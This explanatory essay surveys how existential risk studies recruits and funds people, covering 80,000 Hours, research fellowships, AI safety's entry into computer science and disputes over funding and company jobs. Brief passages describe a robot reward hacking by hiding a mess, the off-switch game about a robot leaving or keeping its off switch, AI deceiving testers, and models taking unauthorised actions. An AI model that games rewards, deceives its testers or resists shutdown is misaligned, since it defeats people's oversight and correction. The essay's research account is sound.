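80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives free careers advice, is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. Its *How to use your career to help reduce existential risk* recommends research, government and non-profit jobs first. "Earning to give", its term for taking a high-paying job to donate, appears near the end of the list of options, alongside journalism and information security. After FTX collapsed, the organisation rewrote its career guide and used the exchange's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a cautionary tale about earning to give.

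The organisation spent about $10.4 million in 2024 and had the equivalent of 37 full-time staff. It helps people into jobs mainly through advice, a job board and headhunting, and the quality of the evidence differs for each.

In an advising call, a person discusses their plans and doubts with an adviser, who may recommend a next step or introduce them to somebody in the field. According to 80,000 Hours, applications rose from 909 in 2020 to 9,444 in 2024, while calls rose from 284 to 1,317. The number of applications per call therefore rose from about three to about seven. People rated the calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness, but this rating does not measure whether they changed jobs. On 80,000 Hours' *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, Rosie Campbell says that advising led directly to a post as assistant director of an AI research centre at Berkeley, though the organisation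 chose which accounts to display. 80,000 Hours has also tried to estimate how far it improves people's careers overall, but says it puts little weight on the results because it is hard to know what people would have done otherwise.

The 80,000 Hours job board published 5,498 vacancies in 2024. The organisation knows of 142 people who found an opportunity through the board that year and thinks the true number could be up to three times as high. For its *Half-year update*, covering late 2025, it surveyed 91 employers and learned of about 181 more placements. The board supplied about 21% of the top candidates for the 45 employers who gave usable answers, though some of those candidates would have found the same vacancies elsewhere. Employers also received more weak applications than the year before.

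Headhunters send an employer a list of people who might suit a vacancy. Between 2023 and mid-2025 they carried out 491 searches and learned of 24 placements they had helped bring about, or about one for every 20 searches. This rate is low, but the evidence behind it is the best of the three. In 15 cases recorded in 2025, the employer had not been considering the person and the person had not applied by another route, so the match would probably not have happened without the search. De Santis reported in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting* that the service helped place more than 40 people between the start of 2025 and August 2026.

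Surveys of how people entered the field mostly cover effective altruism as a whole. In the movement's 2024 survey, 59% of respondents named 80,000 Hours as important for getting involved, making it the most common answer. Asked what had most affected their ability to do good, 34% named 80,000 Hours, second only to personal connections. The survey missed people who read the organisation's advice without joining the movement, and many respondents work on global poverty or animal welfare. The results are decent evidence that people enter the movement through contacts and careers advice, but they don't show how many existential risk researchers came that way.

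### The turn towards AI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 but kept giving advice on many others. Its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) announced that it would now put its active effort into artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The organisation thought AGI might plausibly arrive within a decade, and that people had a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms were fixed. The announcement originally said "by 2030", but the organisation changed this in early 2026 because it had come to think AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030.

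The advisers already favoured people interested in AI, so the organisation's shift towards AI affected them least. Writers largely stopped producing articles on unrelated subjects, though the old ones stayed online. The job board kept listing other roles, since adding a vacancy takes much less work than researching an article, but it raised its standard for them. The organisation said it would do "little to no investigation" of careers outside AI and admitted that this would leave other areas more neglected. It suggested that somebody else start a careers service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

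This is a reasonable choice for an organisation that wants to do the most good and believes AI is the biggest danger, but it is a loss for existential risk studies as a field. A student who wants to work on volcanic winters now gets old articles and fewer vacancies from the field's largest careers service, and the nuclear and food researchers who most need recruits will have to find them in other ways.

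### Small-scale advice and a census

Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute runs a much smaller advising programme that covers a wider range of subjects. In its first open call, Robert de Neufville invited people at any career stage, anywhere in the world, to get in touch about any aspect of global catastrophic risk. The call was aimed particularly at people with doctorates or similar experience, especially in policy or risk analysis, who wanted to know how their expertise might apply. Other organisations could ask the institute to suggest people it knew for vacancies.

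The programme offers conversation, introductions and sometimes a joint project. The joint project may be the most useful, because a newcomer can show the result to an employer. The institute also tells graduate students to put their degrees first, even if that means dropping work for the institute. At the time of the call it could not pay collaborators, which favours people who already have a salary or a grant. There seems to be no public count of participants who later found jobs in the field.

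A different approach is to collect people's details once and show them to many employers. One group ran such a survey, known as a census, for everyone interested in improving humanity's long-term prospects. It shared the answers with more than 150 organisations and individuals who were hiring or looking for a cofounder. Two years later it ran another, limited to people interested in reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Respondents gave a name, an email address and a CV or LinkedIn page, and could add more. More than 100 potential employers or cofounders would see the answers. 80,000 Hours took over the task in 2026 through its own user portal.

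Because people volunteer their details, the census cannot measure how many people work on AI risk. It helps new organisations find people they don't already know. The organisers reported how many employers received the first set of answers, but we cannot tell from that how many people those employers hired.

### How a research fellowship works

Careers advice can tell people where the jobs are but does not teach them to do research. The field relies heavily on fellowships for that training. A newcomer receives a stipend for two or three months and carries out a project with an experienced mentor. Fellowships are much shorter than FHI's two-year Research Scholars Programme was, and people take them before, or instead of, a degree such as Cambridge's.

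ERA, originally the Existential Risk Alliance, runs a fellowship that began within a Cambridge student initiative on existential risk. The University of Chicago's XLab runs one every summer. MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), an AI safety programme with fellows in Berkeley and London, is the largest of the three. ERA's *About the Fellowship*, *Summer AI Safety Opportunities at UChicago XLab* and a MATS call for applicants give their recent terms.

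| | ERA, winter 2027 | XLab, summer 2026 | MATS, summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 10 weeks | 10 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Cohort | 31 in 2023 | 15–20 | About 120 |
| Stipend | £10,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Computing budget | Not specified | $4,000 for technical projects | $12,000 |
| Subjects | AI | AI and nuclear security | AI |

ERA, XLab and MATS have all either focused on AI from the start or moved towards it. In 2023 ERA also took fellows in climate change, biosecurity and nuclear war. XLab invited projects on pathogens and climate migration as recently as 2025. MATS has since broadened slightly, opening a biosecurity track in autumn 2026.

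#### Selection

ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* gives an unusually frank account of its 2023 round. The organisers received 631 applications from 556 people, nearly half of them for AI projects, and interviewed 80. Interviewers asked everyone in a subject the same questions so that they could compare the answers fairly. The final score was a weighted average, with a weight of 5 for the written application and 3 for the interview. An applicant who scored 8 on the application and 4 in the interview would get 6.5, while one who scored 6 and 8 would get 6.75. In practice, the interviews changed the order considerably.

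ERA had planned for about 20 fellows but accepted 31 because so many applicants were good. It asked people to spend no more than two hours on the application form, but the 17 fellows who answered a later survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. Long forms favour people with free time, and ERA said it would shorten the next form.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* records a much larger and more automated selection process for the summer 2026 cohort. A language model initially screened the 2,203 applicants and passed 1,991. AI-graded scores for research skill, technical ability and personal skills helped reduce the pool to 804, who then applied to particular mentors. The mentors' teams ranked 189 people, and 126 received offers. That is 5.7% of applicants, close to the 5% of applications that ERA accepted in 2023.

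#### Mentor and project

At ERA in 2023, fellows proposed a topic, turned it into a plan with a research manager and then worked with a mentor who knew the subject. XLab's fellows also choose their own question, but they have to approach possible mentors themselves, with help from staff. MATS applicants instead choose whom they want to work with before they know whether they have a place, and most fellows then agree on a project with that mentor in the early weeks. MATS has asked fellows for a research plan partway through and a poster at the end, and research managers help them keep to the plan.

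The MATS approach makes mentors more likely to care about the project, but it also ties the choice of subjects to what current mentors study. XLab defends its looser arrangement by arguing that the AI safety literature is shallow enough for a dedicated newcomer to reach its limits in months. This may be true of the ideas, but it is less convincing for methods, because a newcomer can easily repeat the weak probability estimates that are already common in the literature.

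ERA's results suggest that subject knowledge is easier to teach than research methods. ERA ran 34 events with speakers in eight weeks, including an introductory workshop taught largely by staff of the Cambridge centre. Fellows' average rating was 8.4 out of 10 for what they had learned about the subject, but 7.1 for research skills. The organisers attributed the lower score partly to a general lack of training in good methods for existential risk research. Many fellows said the other fellows were among the most valuable parts of the programme.

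#### Cost

Open Philanthropy's *Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship* describes a grant of £661,720. If the grant paid only for the 2023 fellowship, it came to about £21,000 for each of the 31 fellows, but some of it may have paid for staff at other times of year. The EA Forum's *Existential Risk Alliance* reports that ERA had received about $1.75 million in total from Open Philanthropy by December 2023.

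Chicago's costs look similar. Open Philanthropy's *University of Chicago Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program 2024* records a grant of $301,800, and the two grants made the following year totaled $380,800. That later total would be $19,000 to $25,000 per fellow for a cohort of 15 to 20. MATS costs more. Its stipend and computing budget add up to $27,000 per fellow, or about $3.2 million for a cohort of 120, before housing, travel and staff.

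#### What fellows do next

Claire Dennis came to ERA in 2023 from a master's course in public affairs at Princeton and co-wrote a report on how the United Nations might help govern AI. She became a research scholar at the Centre for the Governance of AI and later moved to Microsoft. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes her career and names other former fellows at government institutes and think tanks, but it is a list of successes drawn from more than 200 people.

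In 2023 ERA roughly estimated, from personal contact and some online searching, that about 80% of fellows from its earlier cohorts were still doing something relevant to existential risk and about 60% were doing research. Most were still students, so it was too early to know whether they would stay. ERA had "low" confidence in its assumption that fellows remain in the field.

MATS has better data, but only 46% of its alumni answered its survey. utilistrutil (2024) reported in *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* that 78% of the 72 respondents were working on AI alignment or control, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend or limiting the harm if they don't. The share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the others worked in the area, to 90%, if all of them did. It is probably well above the lower bound, and MATS has since said that about 80% of its alumni work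 directly in AI safety or security. Three alumni told MATS that they were working on AI capabilities, and people in the field disagree about whether such jobs make AI safer.

Even a perfect survey would not show how many people the MATS fellowship had brought into the field. MATS selects the top few per cent of people who already want to work on AI safety, and many of them would have entered the field anyway. Following the 63 people whom mentors ranked in 2026 but put on the waiting list would give a better estimate. They were nearly as strong as the 126 who received offers, so a large difference between the two groups' later jobs would be good evidence that the fellowship mattered.

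When MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025, 32 credited the program with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS concluded that connections and credentials mattered more than skills. This is true if the last three answers are added together, though skills were the most common single answer. A fellowship seems to work partly as training and partly as a credential that employers trust.

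### A model of the field's size

Training more people does not necessarily make a field larger. A simple model with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a field starts with 50 researchers. Every year 10% of them leave and 20 trained people join. If there are N researchers this year, there will be 0.9N + 20 next year. The field stops growing when departures equal arrivals:

0.1N = 20, so N = 200.

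A field that starts with 50 researchers, gains 20 a year and loses 10% of its existing researchers each year would have 148 after ten years and 182 after 20, and would eventually level off at 200. Doubling entrants to 40 a year would double the final size to 400, and so would halving the leaving rate to 5%. If short contracts raised the leaving rate to 20%, 20 entrants a year would sustain only 100 researchers.

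Suppose that every newcomer needs a supervisor, and only a fifth of researchers are experienced enough to supervise. A field of 50 then has ten supervisors. If each can take one newcomer a year, ten people join and five leave, so the field still grows, but more slowly. Once it reaches 100 people, it has enough supervisors for all 20 newcomers, and it still ends up at 200.

If each supervisor can take a newcomer only every other year, five people join and five leave each year, so the field stays at 50 however many people apply. With one newcomer every four years, it shrinks. Recruitment will help only if existing researchers can train more newcomers each year than the number who leave.

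A shortage of posts, by contrast, limits the size of the field however many people are trained. If employers will pay for only 120 researchers, the field fills up after about six years. From then on, 12 people leave each year and 12 of that year's 20 trainees replace them, while the other eight have to go elsewhere. Doubling the number of trainees to 40 a year would leave 28 without posts and add nobody to the field.

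| Limit on the field | After 10 years | After 20 years | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 148 | 182 | 200 |
| Each supervisor takes one newcomer a year | 125 | 174 | 200 |
| Each supervisor takes one every two years | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Each supervisor takes one every four years | 30 | 18 | 0 |
| Only 120 posts | 120 | 120 | 120 |

The model assumes that all researchers are equally likely to leave and omits people who arrive already trained, but it is still useful for asking which shortage the field has.

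Supervisors look scarcer than applicants. ERA and MATS each turn away about 19 in 20 applicants, but ERA wrote in August 2026 that there were "only a handful of mentors and organisations" working to reduce the risks from frontier AI. MATS has a generous ratio of about 100 mentors to 120 fellows, but it has moved to three cohorts a year, so it must find more mentors or ask the same ones to serve more often. A programme on nuclear winter or food supplies could not find nearly that many mentors.

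Jobs are also scarce. In 2025 80,000 Hours said that its automated headhunting was "primarily constrained by the number of impactful roles". Of the MATS alumni in the 2024 survey, 29% described themselves as independent researchers, and 39% said they would benefit from job recommendations. Among 36 fellows in an extension of the spring 2024 programme, MATS found 61% working full-time on AI safety about five months later, and 33% doing independent research. Some people prefer independence, but it usually means living on grants and working without colleagues nearby.

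In 2023, conversations with funders and other organisers had instead led ERA to believe that the field was mainly short of talented people. The two views are compatible if employers want experienced researchers while most trainees are beginners. More summer fellowships would then increase competition for junior jobs long before they produced any senior staff. ERA and MATS both offer some fellows longer placements, which helps a little. ERA's last at least six months, which is still much shorter than a doctorate.

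### Trusted referrals and like-minded recruits

Through career networks, people hear about openings from friends who share their views, so the field fills up with people who will not question its assumptions. This is a drawback for a field that already depends on a few authors and founding texts. The career network of 2012 was openly meant for people who had already decided that existential risk deserved their money.

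The newer programmes are more open, but some still favour people who are already convinced of the field's importance. XLab asks for a "demonstrated commitment" to a career in AI safety or nuclear security. In MATS's main research track, research skills make up half the total score, and they count in full if an applicant's experience is directly relevant, at 85% if it is adjacent and at 60% if it is distant. An applicant from a distant subject who earned 9 out of 10 on everything would therefore end up with 7.2, the same as someone with directly relevant experience who earned 7.2 throughout. Relevant experience doesn't imply agreement with the community's views, and it helps people finish a project in 12 weeks, but those who joined the community earlier are the most likely to have it.

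Defenders of networks can reply that a tiny field has no better way to judge people. The field has no standard degree, and one bad hire can make up a third of a three-person team. A referee who has worked with someone knows whether they finish things, admit mistakes and can keep dangerous biological information confidential, none of which a CV shows. 80,000 Hours also says it knows many people who got unadvertised jobs, and small organisations may not have the staff to read 600 applications.

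This is a good reason to ask people one trusts about a candidate, but it gives little reason to consider only candidates whom one's friends know. Even the largest network misses many people. According to De Santis, about half of the people employers eventually hired for the roles 80,000 Hours searched for had never been in its database of more than 16,000 people.

ERA's 2023 round suggests that open applications can reduce the network's influence on who is selected, but not on who applies. Applicants had most often heard of the fellowship through personal connections and effective altruism groups. Acceptance rates were roughly the same for each source, so the selectors do not seem to have favoured insiders. Women made up 13 of the 31 fellows, a better balance than among the field's authors, but 19 fellows came from the United States or Britain. To change that, ERA would have to advertise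 in different places.

Some fellows come from outside the field. A few of the 2023 fellows had never engaged explicitly with existential risk. One of Chicago's fellows told XLab that they had known hardly anyone interested in the subject before arriving. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists a Harvard doctoral student in applied physics who studies the collective behaviour of ants, cells and centipedes and worked on safety frameworks for AI companies.

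In 2023 ERA told its fellows that it had no official line on most questions, and it invited speakers who disagreed with one another, including the critic David Thorstad. Its organisers thought this had prevented an orthodoxy from forming, though they were judging their own programme.

Established scholars from other subjects are the most likely to bring different assumptions, but summer fellowships aimed at beginners seldom reach them. De Neufville's call was meant to reach them. Recruiting these scholars would also ease the shortage of supervisors, because an experienced epidemiologist, for example, could take on a student within a year of joining the field.

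## How AI safety entered computer science

AI safety is the only part of existential risk studies that has drawn large numbers of established scholars from another discipline. Computer scientists had heard warnings about AI long before many of them worked on its safety. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote in 1960 of a coming "dominance of the machine". Five years later the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Neither man proposed an experiment that other researchers could run.

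After 2000, most people writing about the danger from advanced AI worked outside computer science departments. Bostrom was a philosopher, and Yudkowsky and others at the Singularity Institute published mostly online. They reasoned about machines that nobody could yet build, such as an AI that turns everything within reach into paper clips because its makers gave it no other goal. Their essays supplied much of the field's later vocabulary. But machine-learning researchers build careers by publishing results at conferences, and nobody could get results from a hypothetical superintelligence.

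### The Puerto Rico conference

In January 2015, six months after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out, the Future of Life Institute brought the two groups together in Puerto Rico and kept the press out. The guests included Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a founder of the AI company DeepMind.

In an open letter signed by thousands of people, the institute also called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. It wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" and did not mention extinction. An accompanying list of research questions ranged from legal liability for self-driving cars to the control of machines smarter than people. A researcher interested only in self-driving cars could still sign. Yann LeCun signed, although he later rejected the warnings about extinction.

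Musk then gave the institute $10 million for research. Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July 2015 the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects. The grants averaged roughly $190,000, enough to pay a doctoral student or junior researcher for a few years. Many of the winners worked in ordinary computer science departments, so the grants introduced the subject to students who would not otherwise have read LessWrong.

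### Russell's argument to colleagues

Russell had co-written the standard university textbook on AI, so colleagues could not easily claim that he misunderstood the technology. In 2014 he described the danger as a consequence of how optimisation works. If a system's objective leaves out something people care about, the system will often push that thing to an extreme to gain a little more of what the objective includes. For example, a taxi program told only to minimise journey time would brake as hard as the tyres allowed.

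Russell also often pointed out that civil engineers have no separate specialism in bridges that stay up. On this view, safety is part of doing AI properly. Frickel and Gross would call this good framing because it lets researchers take up safety without feeling disloyal to their discipline.

Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016, and its researchers turned the argument into mathematics. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a robot that can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of costing 20:

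- Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the person knows which case is true and stops the harmful action.

A robot that is unsure what people want has a reason to leave its off switch alone. The reason disappears if the robot is certain, and weakens if the person often makes mistakes. This is a very simple model, but other researchers could check it and look for cases where it fails.

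### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Amodei, Olah and colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They thought people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems.

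| Problem | What the robot might do |
| --- | --- |
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| Reward hacking | Cover up a mess, if its reward depends on seeing no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone, because nobody has time to check every object for it |
| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out new ways to clean |
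| Distributional shift | Use habits learned in a factory that are dangerous in an office |

The side-effects problem shows how a concern about existential risk became a computer science problem. Bostrom's paper-clip machine destroys everything else because its goal includes nothing else, and the robot breaks the vase for the same reason. One proposed remedy was to penalise the robot for changing its surroundings.

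Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a box and loses 1 for each step. The short route takes four steps and breaks a vase, while the long one takes six and breaks nothing. Now suppose the robot also loses λ points for each object, including the delivered box, that ends up different from how it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

| Plan | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
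| --- | --- | --- |
| Short route | 6 | 6 − 2λ |
| Long route | 4 | 4 − λ |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Without the penalty, the robot breaks the vase. The long route is best only when the penalty weight λ is between 2 and 4, and above 4 the robot does nothing. Counting changed objects is also crude, since a moved chair counts the same as a dead cat. How to measure change is a technical question that a doctoral student can work on.

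In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind built tests for several of these problems. In the side-effects test, a program has to push a box out of its way to reach a goal, and one possible push leaves the box permanently stuck in a corner. The program's reward doesn't depend on where the box ends up, but a separate score, hidden from the program, measures the damage. Two standard learning algorithms earned the reward but left the box in the corner, and their scores gave later researchers a baseline to improve on.

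Translating existential risk into computer science problems left out a good deal. Existential risks matter because nobody can recover from them, and an example about a broken vase doesn't capture that. A method that works in a small grid world may also fail on a system capable of deceiving its testers. But researchers could now contribute without accepting Bostrom's view of the future, which is probably the main reason so many did.

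### From conference papers to government institutes

Work on oversight had the largest practical effect. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which behaviour was better. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these comparisons, without anyone writing a formula for a good backflip. AI companies later used the method to train chatbots, including ChatGPT.

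This gave companies a commercial reason to employ safety researchers. It also led to a lasting complaint within AI safety that such research makes dangerous systems easier to sell.

Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the 2016 paper "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", later helped to found Anthropic. Their co-author Paul Christiano became head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. Britain and the United States both announced their institutes in November 2023.

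In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of control, at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research to be a higher priority. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer, but these views are not fringe among AI researchers.

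### How many people work on AI safety

In the most detailed recent headcount, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. He listed organisations and made what he called an intuitive guess for each after looking at staff pages, LinkedIn and research output. At large companies, he tried to count only teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

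Adding up the technical list by employer gives this breakdown:

| Employer | Full-time equivalents | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta | 90 | 15% |
| University groups | 131 | 22% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 8% |
| Non-profits and smaller companies | 332 | 55% |

The total is probably too low. Readers thought the company figures looked small, and one noticed that McAleese always revised past years upward, which would imply an undercount of 50–100%. If so, there were 900 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025. The count also leaves out people who split their time between safety and other work. McAleese's earlier estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical staff, but some of the apparent growth since then comes from adding organisations that were missing from the earlier list.

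A different definition would change the answer much more. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the view that AI safety includes any project aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. That would add research on biased hiring software and self-driving cars, and probably many thousands of people. McAleese's list mostly covers the narrower community that grew out of concern about catastrophe.

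### Ahmed and colleagues' criticism

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the AI safety community's epistemic culture, the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge. They traced how ideas from effective altruism and existential risk studies spread through web forums, careers advice, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

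Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another. Forums and careers advisers bring in recruits, forecasts make the problem seem urgent, and prizes reward work on questions the community already considers important. Members then take jobs in industry, universities and policy, bringing both their moral convictions and their claims about AI. Ahmed and colleagues want outsiders to understand this before accepting the claims, partly because the harms AI already causes are much better documented.

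One reply is that people outside the community share its concern. Most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation. Alexander cited them to rebut a different charge, that AI companies invented the danger for profit, but the result is also relevant here. It is not conclusive, because the community's books and forums may have influenced those academics too.

Another reply is that AI safety researchers built their own institutions because universities offered them so little. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* accepts that this freed them from academia's "baggage", but adds that they may have lost some of its strengths. Those strengths surely include peer review by sceptical strangers.

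Explaining how a belief spread does not show that it is false, and most young fields have close-knit founders. The criticism is strongest for forecasts, which nobody can yet check against the outcome, and weakest for work like the gridworld tests, which critics can rerun.

### The effect on existential risk studies

AI safety has brought far more people and attention to one existential risk than the rest of the field has brought to all the others. More than 1,000 people work on AI safety, but very little of their work appears in the field's own literature, where Jehn and colleagues count only about 40 documents on AI a year. McAleese counts only three people working on AI at the Cambridge centre.

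AI safety has also drawn resources away from other risks. The main careers service and several fellowships have shifted their focus towards AI, and generalists have followed. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) described leaving a funder of existential risk research to help Anthropic, an AI company, design the character of its Claude models. Other risks have lost fewer people than AI safety has gained, though, because most machine-learning researchers would never have studied volcanoes or famine.

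AI safety researchers are drawn away from universities because the strongest models now belong to companies. Anyone who wants to study the inner workings of these models needs a company's permission or a job there. Less than a decade ago, according to Transformer, a handful of graphics chips was enough to train a language model, and a university could afford those.

### Whether to stay at the AI companies

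In 2026 AI safety researchers argued openly over whether to stay at AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 9 September, warning that AI could cause human extinction. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the resignation and calls for a slowdown from company heads had led to a surge of public attention. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explained a move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and wrote that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

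On 8 October Yoshua Bengio addressed company researchers in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He admitted that he had once played down the danger so he could keep doing work he loved. He argued that safety teams were not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicted with the aim of making the next model easier to ship. He offered LawZero, the non-profit he founded in 2025, as an alternative employer. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

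Bengio also conceded that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, which is the main reason to stay. Insiders also have some influence. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July calling for ways to slow automated AI development. Partly in response, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training while they investigated unauthorised actions by their models, though both were reportedly still working on more powerful models.

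Alexander's post *Against SURA* made the strategic case against a general walkout. SURA is his abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen. He argues that if the race continues, survival may depend on whether the leading companies take safety seriously, and that they will do so less if everyone who cares about it has left.

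The Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objected in *Contra Scott on SURA* that any group convinced of its own goodness could justify racing in this way. Alexander answered that his first choice was a mutual pause including governments, and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies (quoted in Pace 2026, *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*). Irving (2026) described an option between racing and giving up in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*: a company could stop capability research, move those staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals did not follow.

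Alexander's argument depends on companies letting their safety staff speak. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to OpenAI's oversight bodies a week after the company fired them from safety jobs. They denied leaking information to the press and said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. This is their side of a disputed story, but if their former colleagues are afraid, staying at OpenAI is less worthwhile than it was.

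Neither side has a rule that fits everyone. Someone who can delay a release has a better reason to stay than someone whose research mainly makes a model more marketable. Those who leave can probably find colleagues, since McAleese counted over three times as many technical safety researchers at non-profits and smaller companies as at the four big companies. But they cannot easily replace their access to unreleased models.

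### Steps that other risks could copy

Other fields could easily copy the small conference followed by open grants, and $7 million would pay for a lot of research in a subject that needs greenhouses instead of data centres. It would be harder to find an advocate like Russell, someone of similar standing who could tell volcanologists or crop scientists that studying the worst case is part of their ordinary job.

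Restating the danger as testable problems looks like the most useful step to borrow from AI safety. Researchers who study food production after a catastrophe could set a standard test, such as how much protein a crop yields per square metre in dim, cold conditions, and let any agronomist try to beat the record. Climate modellers could simulate the same smoke from a nuclear war in different models and compare the predicted harvests. Pandemic researchers could measure how many people a new virus infects before sewage monitoring detects it. They would have to avoid some tests, because a public benchmark for making viruses more dangerous would help attackers.

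Company teams will be much harder to reproduce for other existential risks. Technology firms hired AI safety researchers partly because the same skills improved their products, a benefit that research on volcanic eruptions doesn't offer. Insurers have some interest in rare disasters, as Amlin's funding of FHI showed, but they have little reason to fund a whole discipline.

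## Concentrated funding and the dispute over independence

Much of the money for existential risk studies has come from a few people who made fortunes in technology. Critics say the field has lost its independence as a result, but they often treat three claims as one: that donors dictate researchers' conclusions, that recruitment selects people who already agree, and that the field's founding assumptions are wrong. These claims need separate evidence, because a field could let everyone publish freely and still hire only people who already agree, and its assumptions could be right even so.

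### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the field's largest funder. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its total giving for 2025 at more than $1 billion, including over $200 million from outside donors. Roughly four fifths therefore came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Much of the total went to unrelated causes such as malaria, housing and farm animals.

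| Funder | Main source of its money | Known sums |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | Tuna and Moskovitz | $157 million for technical AI safety in 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | Elon Musk, then Vitalik Buterin | $10 million from Musk; cryptocurrency worth roughly $665 million from Buterin in 2021 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Founders Pledge | Entrepreneurs who pledge part of their wealth | $10.8 million for catastrophic risks in 2025 |
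| Public and academic funders | Taxes and endowments | €2 million from the European Research Council to FHI; over $200 million from Canada and Germany to LawZero |

Nobody seems to have published a complete account of the field's income, so each funder's share is easier to work out for a single institute. About two thirds of the money in Sandberg's list of FHI's main grants came from Open Philanthropy, and less than a tenth from the European Research Council.

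Tallinn, the Skype engineer who helped to start the Cambridge centre, gives mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Several recommenders separately estimate how much good the first dollars to each applicant would do and how quickly the benefit of further dollars would fall. Software then calculates how each recommender would divide the money. The recommenders compare results and may revise them before the donor makes the final decision. A single enthusiastic recommender can win some money for an unusual project that a committee would have voted down. This is a sensible way to get several opinions, but the money still comes from one fortune.

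Funding sources have become somewhat more varied. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* counted five new grantmaking bodies since the start of 2023. A fairly small donor can also matter a great deal in a neglected area. Founders Pledge describes itself as one of the largest funders of unofficial diplomacy on catastrophic risks, including talks between Americans, Chinese and Russians on nuclear stability, though its whole catastrophic risk programme had 15 grantees in 2025.

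Government funding has grown most for AI. Canada and Germany have together committed more to LawZero, a single organisation, than Coefficient Giving spent in total on technical AI safety in 2025.

### What donors' priorities do to the field

By December 2021, Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on AI, $99 million for biosecurity and $37 million for other work on global catastrophic risks, according to figures Cremer and Kemp took from its database. AI's share was 59%, though some of the AI grants had nothing to do with existential risk. Funding for AI safety has grown quickly since. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* cites an estimate that total spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone spent 17 times that amount on technical AI safety, more than three times what it had spent in 2024.

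Coefficient Giving has one fund for AI and another for biosecurity. Its *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a third, for work that falls outside those two, which has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. But even there the funder focuses primarily on AI and bioengineering, so a volcano researcher who applies is seeking money from managers who mostly think about other subjects.

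Donors' priorities can shape a literature even when no one tells researchers what to conclude, but they probably do not fully explain the field's emphasis on AI. Jehn and colleagues note that many of the early scholars were already particularly interested in AI, and some donors gave money because those scholars had persuaded them.

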